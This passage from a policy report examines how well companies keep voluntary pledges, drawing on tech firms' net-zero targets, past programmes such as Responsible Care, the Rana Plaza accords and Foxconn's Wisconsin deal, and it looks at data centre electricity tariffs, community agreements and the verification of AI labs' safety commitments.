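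No published promise clearly required this delay. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and Amodei presented the decision as voluntary. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety than that its written policy can require it to. It also weakens the claim that a company which loosens its policy has stopped caring about the risk. But without the promise, Anthropic can also choose not to pause.

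Amodei claims a longer record of such decisions, writing that "at many points" Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. He adds that circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see, so even a decision that hurt the company may not have been voluntary.

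Anthropic has moved quickly on at least one recent promise. In his September essay, Amodei committed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with some. It is too early to judge the training delay because Anthropic does not plan to start pretraining until January, and nobody outside the company can see when a training run begins.

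## How did earlier corporate pledges turn out?

Many older corporate pledges have run their full term, so they are better evidence of how often companies keep voluntary promises than the AI companies' short record. In a study of 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, about three in five reported meeting them, and nearly a third stopped reporting on them. These figures don't show whether promising changed what companies did, and research on voluntary programmes often finds that it changed little. Companies have kept their promises better when outsiders checked on them and could withhold money or orders.

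### The technology companies' climate targets

Between 2019 and 2021, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta) and Google each set a date for reaching net zero, when a company removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Microsoft promised to be "carbon negative", removing more than it emits. Facebook's *Net zero carbon* extended the company's promise to its whole supply chain, which includes making the chips, steel and concrete for its data centres.

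| Company | Promise | Change since the baseline | Change in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | Up 58% since 2019 | Up 16% |
| Google | Net zero by 2030, with emissions halved from 2019 | Up 81% since 2019 | Up 18% |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | Up 58% since the 2020 financial year | Up 25% |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030 | Supply chain emissions more than double the 2021 level | Up 45% |

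The long-run figures for Amazon and Google come from Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026) and the trade publication ESG Dive. Amazon's total includes its delivery business. Google would have to cut its current emissions by 72% in five years to reach half its 2019 level by 2030.

AI is the main reason for the change of direction. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, yet its emissions from electricity fell by 3%, according to Axios. Its total emissions rose largely because of the manufacturing of AI hardware. Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy that year, more than in the previous two years combined. It estimates that its 2025 footprint would have been five times larger without its efforts, which may be roughly right, but its promise was about its actual emissions.

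Companies can still reach net zero by paying others to remove carbon dioxide, such as by planting forests. Microsoft expects the 29 removal projects it added in 2025 to remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades. That averages about 1.5 million tonnes a year, while Microsoft emitted 20.3 million in its 2025 financial year. It has other removal contracts, but it would need many more to offset emissions at that level.

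Meta is the first of the four to question its deadline in public. Clancy (2026) reports in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* that the company said in November 2026 it was "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including the 2030 goal. Meta blames growth it did not foresee, slow connections for new clean power and a shortage of low-carbon building materials. It has contracted for more than 30 gigawatts of clean energy, but less than half of that capacity is running. Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* that Entergy is pursuing seven new gas-fired units in Louisiana, totalling more than 5,200 MW, to serve Meta's data centres.

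The other three companies officially still have their deadlines. Amazon's head of sustainability said that data centres would push the company's emissions up for years to come (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*). Google used to call its operations carbon neutral, but by 2024 it had dropped that claim and was concentrating on the 2030 goal (Fortune, 2024, *AI has destroyed Google's promise of carbon neutrality*).

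None of the net-zero promises is due yet, so the verdict on all four is "too early to judge". But the three for 2030 are far off track. The companies made them before they knew how much electricity and concrete AI would need, and they kept building for AI when that conflicted with cutting emissions.

### How can a company use "100% renewable" power while its emissions rise?

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each report that they matched all the electricity they used in their latest reporting year with renewable or clean energy. Over the same period, Meta's emissions from purchased electricity rose almost 38%, and Amazon's rose 34%, according to Amazon.

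The claim is based on certificates that wind and solar farms earn, one for each megawatt-hour they generate. Whoever holds a certificate can claim that the power was renewable. A company that buys one certificate for every megawatt-hour it uses in a year has matched 100% of its consumption, even if the wind farm is far away and the data centre runs on gas at night.

Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a day, half of it after dark (the numbers are invented). Its owner buys certificates from a solar farm that generates 1,000 megawatt-hours a day, all in daylight. At night, gas plants supply the data centre's 500 megawatt-hours and emit about 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The data centre counts as 100% renewable over a year, but only 50% renewable if its use is matched to the farm's output hour by hour. The farm's daytime surplus may still replace gas power for somebody else. But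 if the farm would have operated anyway, the purchase has cut no emissions.

Companies report their electricity emissions in two ways. Trellis explains that the location-based figure reflects the grids that supply them, while the market-based figure deducts their renewable contracts. Meta's total for 2025 was 21.7 million tonnes by the location-based method and 11.9 million by the market-based method. Electricity contracts and certificates do not reduce the emissions from building a data centre, and supply chains account for 76% of Amazon's footprint.

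Under the rules, a company could build a gas-fired plant for a new data centre, buy cheap certificates from an existing Texas wind farm and call the project zero-carbon, according to Semafor's *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint*. GHG Protocol, which writes the rules, has proposed counting certificates only if the power comes from the right region in the right hour. Its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* argues that this would stop companies from reporting power they could not have consumed. Google has backed stricter accounting, while Amazon and Meta defend the present system. Only 22% of those who commented on the proposal strongly favoured hourly matching.

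Microsoft's reported emissions from electricity rose tenfold when it stopped buying certificates on their own from existing wind and solar farms, according to S&P Global (2026). Buying these certificates is one of the weaker methods of meeting a clean-energy pledge, and Microsoft says the money will do more good in new projects. It also aims to match its electricity use with clean energy hour by hour by 2030, but by May 2026 it was discussing whether to delay or abandon that target, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources.

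Amazon can fairly say that it kept its promise on renewable electricity early. It aimed for 100% by 2030, moved the date up to 2025 and reported reaching the target in 2023. The promise was to match its electricity use with renewable energy on a yearly basis, which a company can do through purchases.

### What happened to 1,041 targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines the outcomes of older emissions targets that had already expired. It uses the answers that companies give each year to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data. It includes only substantial targets, which ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from its purchased energy. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

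A target counted as achieved if the company reported full progress, and as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had fallen short. If the company stopped mentioning an unfinished target before 2021, the target counted as having disappeared.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

For every company that admitted missing its target, nearly four stopped mentioning theirs. The Finnish airline Finnair, for example, left its 2020 target out of its accounts for that year and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some of the companies that stopped mentioning a target had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But among those whose results could be calculated from disclosed emissions,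 63% would have missed the original target. If that share held for all 320 companies that stopped mentioning their targets, the overall success rate would be about 72%.

Even the lower figure of 61% may overstate how well companies in general meet their targets. The companies reported their own progress, and those with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others that answered CDP's survey. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain them. Overambition does not seem to explain the failures either, since harder targets were no more likely to fail.

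Few companies suffered for missing their targets. Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure themselves. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings across the group, though announcing the targets had improved both the companies' ratings and their press coverage. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz underperformed around the time of the coverage, but two cases are weak evidence. Companies therefore have a reason to announce targets and keep quiet about missing them, since any penalty would fall on those that admit it.

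Climate targets are so common among large American companies that setting one does little to show which companies mean it. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

### Does joining a voluntary programme change what a company does?

A company can meet a target it would have met anyway, so researchers who study voluntary programmes try to separate the effect of joining from selection, the fact that some kinds of company are more likely to join.

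A programme can look more effective than it is if the factories that join were already cutting their pollution. Suppose those factories cut pollution by 30% over five years, while factories that stay out cut theirs by 10%. If the joiners were already on course to cut 25%, the programme accounts for only 5 of the 20 percentage points between the two groups. Researchers can allow for this by comparing each factory with its own earlier trend, or with a similar-sized factory in the same industry that did not join. They can also look for something that made companies more likely to join but did not otherwise affect their pollution. Each method can fail if the joiners differ in some way that the data do not capture, such as having a new manager who cares about the environment.

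Responsible Care is the best-studied case. The American chemical industry's trade association started it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours, but faced no explicit penalty for falling behind. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of similar plants. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

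Unexpectedly, heavier polluters were more likely to be members. They should have had more easy ways to cut pollution, which makes their slow progress look worse. King and Lenox's explanation is that a company could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expense to others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a different method and a longer period, and estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. The association later began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems.

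The evidence on the 33/50 programme is more mixed. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and the country reached the 50% goal a year early. But the agency measured cuts against 1988 levels, three years before the programme began, so companies got credit for some cuts they had already made.

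Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, accounted for which chemical companies chose to join and still found that joining reduced releases. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) later excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that the law was phasing out anyway, and found no reduction from joining in several industries. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) attributed the participants' cuts to a trend that had started before the programme. The programme may have helped some companies cut releases, but the headline reduction is weak evidence that it did.

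*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) studied 133 large American electric utilities, some of which had joined a government scheme to cut greenhouse gases. On average, participants did no better than non-participants. Those that joined early cut their emissions more than those that joined late, perhaps because the latecomers wanted the credit without the work. Most of the organisations behind the White House pledge on data centres also joined late, so they too may do less than those that joined early.

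### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands responded with two rival five-year programmes to make their suppliers' factories safe.

More than 200 brands, most of them European, eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. It was a contract with trade unions, which had half the seats on its governing committee. Inspectors who answered to the Accord and not to any one brand examined about 1,600 factories and published what they found. Brands had to help make repairs affordable, and they had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke the contract.

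Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The companies controlled it, and unions had no comparable right to enforce its members' promises. It was otherwise tougher than critics expected. It hired qualified engineers, used similar technical standards, published inspection results and cut off factories that did not make repairs.

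By the end of 2018, both programmes reported that factories had fixed about nine in ten of the hazards inspectors first found, although many repairs came well after their deadlines. The repair rates therefore do not show that a legally binding promise worked better. The comparison is also imperfect, because many factories supplied brands in both groups, so each programme could count repairs that the other's inspectors had brought about, and because the Alliance had a stricter rival to keep up with.

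The contract mattered when a brand resisted. In 2016 the unions brought arbitration cases against two brands, alleging that they had failed to make suppliers repair factories on time or to help pay for the repairs. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. Nobody outside the Alliance had an equivalent way to make its members pay. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while many of the Accord's brands signed further binding agreements.

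Unlike Responsible Care, both programmes gave the people who had to do the work a strong reason to do it. A garment factory that failed an inspection could lose its customers.

### Foxconn's 13,000 jobs

In July 2017 Foxconn announced that it would invest $10 billion in a factory for large display screens in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and employ up to 13,000 people. The state offered it tax credits worth up to $2.85 billion, or about $219,000 for each promised job, and a sales tax exemption worth about $150 million.

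Foxconn never built that factory. It put up smaller buildings and changed its plans several times. To earn credits for 2019, it needed at least 520 eligible employees by the end of the year. It claimed 550, but the state counted only 281 and refused to pay. Foxconn had also missed the minimum the year before.

The contract protected the state because the credits depended on how many people Foxconn hired and how much it invested, and state officials measured both. In 2021 the state and Foxconn replaced it with a contract worth up to $80 million in return for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment. This cut the most the state could owe by $2.77 billion. Foxconn later employed roughly 1,000 people at the site, far fewer than it had promised but enough to earn some of the credits under the new contract.

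Local people had less protection. The village and county spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes before the jobs existed, and dozens of households had to leave their homes. Electricity customers paid for a new power line and substation that cost more than $100 million. But the village had one good safeguard, which worked like a minimum electricity bill. From 2023, Foxconn had to pay property tax as if its development were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it had built.

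Microsoft started buying land in the area in 2023 and built its Fairwater data centre campus there, so it now uses some of the roads, pipes and power lines built for Foxconn. Microsoft has forecast about 800 permanent jobs once its second data centre there is running. Mount Pleasant was lucky, but Foxconn still broke its promise, and a village with a worse location might still be paying for empty land.

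### When did companies keep their word?

Companies did best on promises that cost little relative to their profits and that they could keep by buying something, as Amazon did with renewable power, and worst on those that would have required slower growth. The four technology companies could have met their emissions targets much more easily by building fewer data centres, but none of them chose to.

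When promises were expensive to keep, outside checks mattered most if they had consequences. Wisconsin officials counted Foxconn's workers before paying the company, and brands in Bangladesh could stop buying from unsafe factories. Disclosure alone has a weaker record. Jiang and colleagues found that companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure were less likely to achieve their targets, because more of the targets disappeared. This may only mean that it is harder to claim success falsely in those countries.

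Local pledges resemble the Foxconn deal fairly closely. A data centre is a physical project in a known place, and it needs permits, power and often tax breaks from public bodies that can attach conditions. The main difference is that Wisconsin withheld money Foxconn wanted, while a company spending tens of billions of dollars on a campus may care much less about a few million in tax credits than about opening on time.

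Safety pledges are more like the emissions targets. The company sets its own threshold, reports its own progress and can revise both, and a competitor's progress can make the promise harder to keep every year. Even so, the 61% success rate is a poor guide to how often safety pledges will be kept, because most of the companies in that study were making modest cuts with known methods and could measure the result in tonnes. An AI lab may have to give up months of progress to keep a promise about a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

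Rana Plaza is a closer parallel in one respect, because a building with a cracked frame can look safe enough to work in until it collapses. But engineers already knew how to test concrete and design fire exits, and the brands agreed to inspections only after more than a thousand people had died.

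## What verification would make local pledges credible?

Utilities already meter the power and water that data centres use, and companies know how many people they employ, so checking a local pledge does not require new science. But residents often can't see those figures, and a company often loses nothing if it falls short of what it promised. Large-load tariffs do the most to fix this for electricity, because they turn a company's promise to pay into a debt it owes the utility. Other instruments can do something similar for water and jobs. None of these instruments can fully verify a promise that data centres will not raise anyone's bill.

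| Instrument | What it measures | Who checks | What a breach costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff | Power reserved and power used | The utility and the state commission | Minimum bills, an exit fee, lost collateral | Effects on market prices |
| Site-level reporting | Power and water used at each site | A regulator, if it can see the meter readings | A fine, or only bad publicity | Effects on bills |
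| Community benefit agreement | Whatever the contract specifies | The council or a local committee | Damages set in the contract | Neighbours who are not parties to it |
| Repayable tax break | Jobs and investment | The state agency that granted it | Some or all of the tax break | Jobs lost elsewhere |

### What a half-used data centre owes in Virginia and Ohio

A large-load tariff protects other customers mainly by charging the data centre a minimum bill. It also requires a long contract to keep that bill in force, an exit fee to replace it if the company leaves, and collateral to help cover it if the company goes bankrupt.

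The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) set these terms, starting in January 2027, for large customers of Dominion Energy, the state's biggest utility. A few months earlier, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) announced a settlement between the utility AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. Power Magazine and the law firm Vorys describe its terms.

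| | Virginia (Dominion) | Ohio (AEP Ohio) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Any steady user of 25 MW or more | Data centres above 25 MW |
| **Contract** | 14 years, including up to 4 to reach full demand | Up to 4 years to reach full demand, then at least 8 |
| **Minimum for transmission and distribution** | 85% of contracted demand | Up to 85%, depending on size |
| **Minimum for generation** | 60% of contracted demand | None |
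| **Collateral** | $1.5 million per MW, less for good credit | Required unless the company has strong credit and plenty of cash |
| **Fee for leaving early** | All the remaining minimum charges | Three years of minimum charges |

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 MW but uses only 50 MW. In Virginia it must pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation. In Ohio it must pay for up to 85 MW of delivery, compared with 65 MW under AEP Ohio's old terms. It owes AEP Ohio no minimum for generation, because the utility delivers power that customers can buy from competing suppliers.

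If delivery cost $5,000 per MW each month and generation cost $10,000 (both prices are invented), the Virginia customer would pay $1.5 million a month for the full 100 MW. Without a minimum, it would pay $750,000 for the 50 MW it uses. Under Virginia's terms it would pay $1,025,000, which is $475,000 less than the full amount. Dominion may be able to recover some of that difference by using the spare power plants for other customers. That is a reasonable argument for a lower minimum on generation than on delivery, since it is much harder to find another use for a power line to a half-empty building.

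The exit fee is much stricter in Virginia. If the same customer left with six years remaining, it would owe about $74 million, unless another customer took over its capacity. Under Ohio's fee of three years' charges, it would owe half that.

In Virginia, a customer contracting for 100 MW must post $150 million in collateral, though a company with excellent credit could post as little as $45 million. The richest technology companies therefore post the least. This makes sense when the company itself signs the contract, but collateral matters more when the customer is a small developer with one building and one tenant. Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year.

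Virginia also lets companies reduce their contracts if they reserved too much capacity. With three years' notice, a customer can give up 20% of its capacity without charge, and another 30% if another customer takes it. The half-used data centre could therefore cut its contract to 80 MW without finding another customer, and would then pay for 68 MW of delivery and only the 50 MW of generation it uses.

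### What these tariffs leave out

Virginia's new tariff greatly reduces the cost left to other customers if a utility builds for a data centre that never opens. E3 (2026), in an analysis apparently prepared for the data centre developer CloudHQ, estimated that the new terms would cut the net cost to the system in that case by about 86% compared with the old tariff.

The tariff does much less about data centres that open and use all the power they reserved. A minimum bill doesn't determine how the commission divides the cost of Dominion's power plants between data centres and households. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025), a release from an advocacy group, objects that the commission put off that decision and asked Dominion for a plan in its 2027 rate case. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator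 Lucas Letter* (2026) estimated that one proposal for dividing the costs differently would save a typical household about $5.52 a month in 2027, or $66 a year.

The generation minimum also leaves out what Dominion pays for capacity in PJM's market. Even if the minimum included that cost, it would not cover the data centre's effect on the price everyone else pays.

The rules also have gaps for older sites. The contract and collateral rules apply only to customers who start service from 2027, and the minimum charges exempt customers that Dominion already served before 2016. These exceptions are significant because the state already has so many data centres. The commission also has not decided what to do with the money from exit fees. Dominion has to report the fees and propose how to treat them, but they will help the customers they are meant to protect only if the commission uses them to lower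 rates.

### Tariffs are getting stricter

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle examined 55 large-load tariffs and similar frameworks across the United States. The median minimum contract was 12 years in tariffs proposed since 2025, compared with five years in older ones, according to the American Public Power Association. Minimum bills, collateral requirements and direct charges for customers' own equipment are now well established. More tariffs now include exit fees and rules on how quickly a customer must reach the demand it reserved.

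Some newer tariffs also contain "hold-harmless" mechanisms, which are meant to show that existing customers are not subsidising new ones. These come closest to checking the promise that most residents care about. They require an estimate of what the utility would have spent without the data centre, so their value depends on who makes the estimate and whether outsiders can examine it.

The survey covers what tariffs contain, not how well they have worked. Many are too new for a data centre to have left early or gone bankrupt under them. The minimum load at which a tariff applies also ranges from 0.3 to 150 MW. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that the average threshold has risen sharply since early 2025. A higher threshold spares ordinary factories, but it also exempts larger data centres.

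### Do strict tariffs drive investment away?

Ohio's manufacturers opposed the tariff even though it applies only to data centres. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) argues that it singles out one kind of customer on weak evidence and will discourage investment. The group fears that other heavy users could face similar tariffs. Virginia avoided part of this objection by defining its rate class by size and steadiness of use instead of by industry, but a data centre whose average use is below 75% of its peak falls outside the class.

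The manufacturers also doubt that minimum bills help other customers. *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) points out that AEP told investors its contractual minimums were helping to raise revenue. The association's expert witness testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". Guaranteed income could encourage a utility to build too much. Regulators can reduce that risk by checking that each project is necessary and by counting the minimum payments when they next set everyone's rates.

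AEP Ohio said in autumn 2025 that its queue of data centre requests had shrunk from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after the tariff took effect, which is some evidence that the tariff put companies off. But developers often ask several utilities for power and build in only one place, so many of the withdrawn requests might never have become data centres even without the tariff. A utility that no longer plans for those requests can avoid building lines nobody needs. To find out whether Ohio lost investment, researchers would have to check whether the developers who withdrew built elsewhere.

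Tariffs don't always cause delay either. AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centre connections, and when the commission approved the tariff, it ordered the utility to start accepting them again. A company that is serious about building may be better off with a demanding contract than an indefinite wait.

### Meters that residents can read

A tariff can force a company to pay without requiring it to disclose anything to its neighbours. For water especially, residents need figures for each site, because annual company-wide totals hide how much is used in dry basins and in hot months. A useful report would give a site's monthly power and water use, its highest daily water use, the source of its water, and how much power and water the company had reserved. The utility should supply the readings from its own meters so that residents don't have to rely on the company's word.

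Reporting is fairly cheap because the meters are already there. The main objection is that competitors might work out how many chips a site contains from the power it uses, but they can already learn much of this from public estimates such as Epoch AI's. Publishing the figures a few months late would reduce the remaining risk while keeping them useful to a town.

Governments have been cautious about making companies report. The European Union has required medium-sized and large data centres to report their energy and water use since 2024, but it publishes only combined totals, so a town can't look up the figures for a nearby site. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required data centres to report their water use. He said he was reluctant to impose rigid requirements without understanding their full effect on businesses and consumers.

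Site-level reporting would have answered several questions about The Dalles and Botetourt County without a lawsuit. It would be less useful for checking promises about electricity bills, because a meter doesn't measure a data centre's effect on prices.

### Contracts with the community

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises specific things to a town or a coalition of local groups, usually in return for their support. In one of the best-known early examples, from 2001, the developers of an entertainment district next to the Staples Center in Los Angeles agreed to local hiring goals, affordable housing and money for parks. For a data centre, an agreement could cap water use and noise or set a date for opening a recycling plant.

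The agreement has to specify what happens if the company misses a target. It can set damages in advance, so that the town doesn't have to prove how much each missed target cost it. The damages have to exceed what the company would gain by missing the target. Suppose a company promised a $200 million water recycling plant and can earn 5% on its money elsewhere. Putting off the spending for a year is worth about $10 million to it, or $27,000 a day. Damages of $10,000 a day would be cheaper than keeping the promise on time. But the town can't set damages as high as it likes, because American courts often refuse to enforce damages far out of proportion to the likely harm.

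xAI would also have had a stronger reason to finish the recycling plant if Memphis had kept its right to buy back the company's land until the plant was running.

A community benefit agreement protects only people who can enforce it, either because they are party to it or because it gives them that right. It also has to bind whoever buys the site and, if possible, the AI company that rents it. Otherwise, a landlord can make the promise and then sell the building to someone who doesn't have to keep it. Small towns may struggle to negotiate with a company whose legal budget is larger than the town's entire budget. A state could help by publishing sample terms and paying for independent lawyers and engineers.

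### Tax breaks that companies have to repay

A clawback requires a company to repay a tax break if it doesn't deliver the jobs or investment it promised. One full set of equipment would save the typical Atlanta complex roughly $72 million in sales tax. If the company promised 300 permanent jobs in return but created 200, a proportional clawback would make it repay a third, or $24 million. An all-or-nothing rule would make it repay the full $72 million, which gives it a stronger reason to hire, but officials may be reluctant to enforce such a harsh penalty over a small shortfall.

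A state is safer paying only after the jobs exist, as Wisconsin did with Foxconn, because it then doesn't have to recover money from a company that may have left or gone bankrupt. This is harder with a sales tax exemption, because the company gets the benefit each time it buys equipment. The state could instead collect the tax and refund it once an auditor has checked the payroll.

A clawback also does little if its target is easy to meet. Virginia generally requires a data centre to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs to qualify for its sales tax exemption, and a campus that costs billions can easily do both. The job count should separate the operator's staff from contractors and leave out "supported" jobs.

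Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, wants to use tax breaks to enforce promises about electricity as well. In June 2026 he announced standards that include making developers pay the full cost of new generation built for them. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the state would give its sales tax exemption only to data centres certified as meeting the standards. The exemption should be worth more than $517 million a year by the 2030–31 financial year, so losing it would be a far larger penalty than most fines.

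### Nondisclosure agreements

All these instruments are weaker if officials have promised to keep the figures secret. Before discussing a project, developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The officials may be unable to tell residents which company is coming or how much power and water it wants. By the time the agreement ends, the council may already have approved the land deal or tax break, leaving residents without their best chance to bargain.

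Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed such agreements. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials signed one for a large project known only as Project Blue. Reporters later found a county memo that named Amazon's cloud business as the user. The city council unanimously rejected the project in August 2025.

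The Senate report found that Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to stop requiring these agreements, but Google and Meta have not. All four companies have promised to cover the full cost of their power, but a town dealing with Google or Meta may find that promise harder to check.

Even the better policies cover only agreements with local governments. A data centre's electricity price is usually in its contract with the utility, which can stay secret, and developers who build for an AI company may have their own nondisclosure agreements. Microsoft and Amazon could close these gaps by requiring disclosure in the leases they sign.

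Companies have one good reason for secrecy, which is that landowners will raise their prices if they learn that a company like Google is looking for a site. That justifies keeping the company's name secret until it has secured the land, but not keeping the water contract secret after it has applied for a permit. A state could require companies to publish their expected power and water demand a fixed period, such as 60 days, before any public vote.

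Information that companies report to regulators may not become public. Virginia's commission ordered Dominion to report each year how much capacity large customers had given up or transferred, but left open whether the public could see the numbers.

### Why the Senate blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress tried in 2026 to spread protections like Virginia's to other states. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act 52 to 0 in July, according to its *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026), and the full House passed it 417 to 3 in September.

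Under the version before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), a data centre would pay "the full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it, even if it left early. This is a strong standard, close to the but-for standard that the seven companies would not accept. The data centre would also have to provide money or a financial guarantee before the utility built anything. The standard would apply to new contracts for sites with peak demand of at least 100 MW, four times the threshold in Virginia and Ohio.

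But states would only have to consider adopting it. They would have a year to start and two years to decide. A state could skip this process if its legislature had already voted on a comparable standard, even if the vote was against it.

That is why most Senate Democrats opposed the bill. On 17 September Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote, and proposed his own bill to make large users finance the grid equipment they need. A Republican senator then blocked Heinrich's bill, as Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports. On 30 September a motion to take up the House bill failed 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes it needed, with four Democrats in favor. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*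 (2026).

Schumer's objection was accurate, because no data centre would have had to pay more unless a state chose to require it. The Republican leader, John Thune, replied that Democrats just wanted to deny Republicans a win in an election year. That may have been part of their motive, since the bill's main Senate supporter, Jon Husted, was in a close race in Ohio, and nearly every House Democrat had backed the bill.

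The bill's weakness also has a legal explanation. States, not Congress, have traditionally set retail electricity rates. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make state commissions consider federal standards, partly because the commissions remained free to reject them. Later rulings limit Congress's power to order states to carry out federal policy. A mandatory bill would be easier to defend in court if it put the duty on data centre companies, as Heinrich's does. The broader energy bill that the Senate agreed to debate in November also contains a mandatory provision.

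The bill's failure may not have cost ratepayers much. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already under way as more states adopted large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

### State laws and PJM's rules

States have taken different approaches to data centres' electricity costs. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that put large data centres in a separate rate class and required long contracts. Texas made large users pay the upfront costs of connecting to the grid, but rejected separate tariffs for them, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. California told its utility commission to study whether data centres were shifting costs to other customers. Georgia's legislature considered a bill to ban utilities from passing data centres' costs to ordinary customers, but did not pass it.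 The same pledge may therefore be enforceable in one state but not in another.

One objection to strict state rules is that companies will build where the rules are weakest. On a shared grid such as PJM's, a state with strict rules could lose the tax revenue and still pay the higher capacity price. Common rules across the grid would reduce that problem.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can require some of those rules because it oversees PJM. In December 2025 it found that PJM's rules for data centres built beside power plants were unreasonable, partly because they were unclear about what service those customers could buy and on what terms. It ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service, including options for customers that limit how much power they take from the grid. In January 2026 PJM's board set out a broader plan under which large new users could bring their own new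 generation or accept that PJM might cut their supply early in a shortage.

By July the federal regulator had also given PJM and five other grid operators 60 days to defend or revise their rules for connecting large users. Klaus and MacCarthy describe the order as an attempt to help data centres connect. Faster connections could push prices higher unless new supply arrives at the same time.

Limits on how much power a data centre takes from the grid are easy to check, because the grid operator knows when it ordered a cut and the meter shows whether the site complied. Anthropic has promised to invest in systems that reduce its power use at peak demand, but has not said by how much. That promise would become testable if its sites signed up for a service with a fixed limit and a penalty for exceeding it.

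## What verification would make safety pledges credible?

A power meter can show whether a data centre cut its consumption when the grid operator told it to, but nothing so simple shows whether a lab has kept a safety promise. Outsiders would need test results, internal records and the reasoning behind the company's decisions, which they mostly see only when the company chooses to share them. California and the European Union now require the largest labs to write and follow safety frameworks, and New York will from January 2027. These laws help, but each company still decides much of what its framework says. The most useful idea to borrow from electricity regulation is probably an independent monitor with a legal right to the data.

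### Why safety has no meter

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI safety to electricity use, which can be metered. An auditor with access to a company's chip logs could check a promise like OpenAI's to devote 20% of its computing power to one research problem. Most safety promises concern things that are harder to measure, such as whether safeguards have reduced a risk enough.

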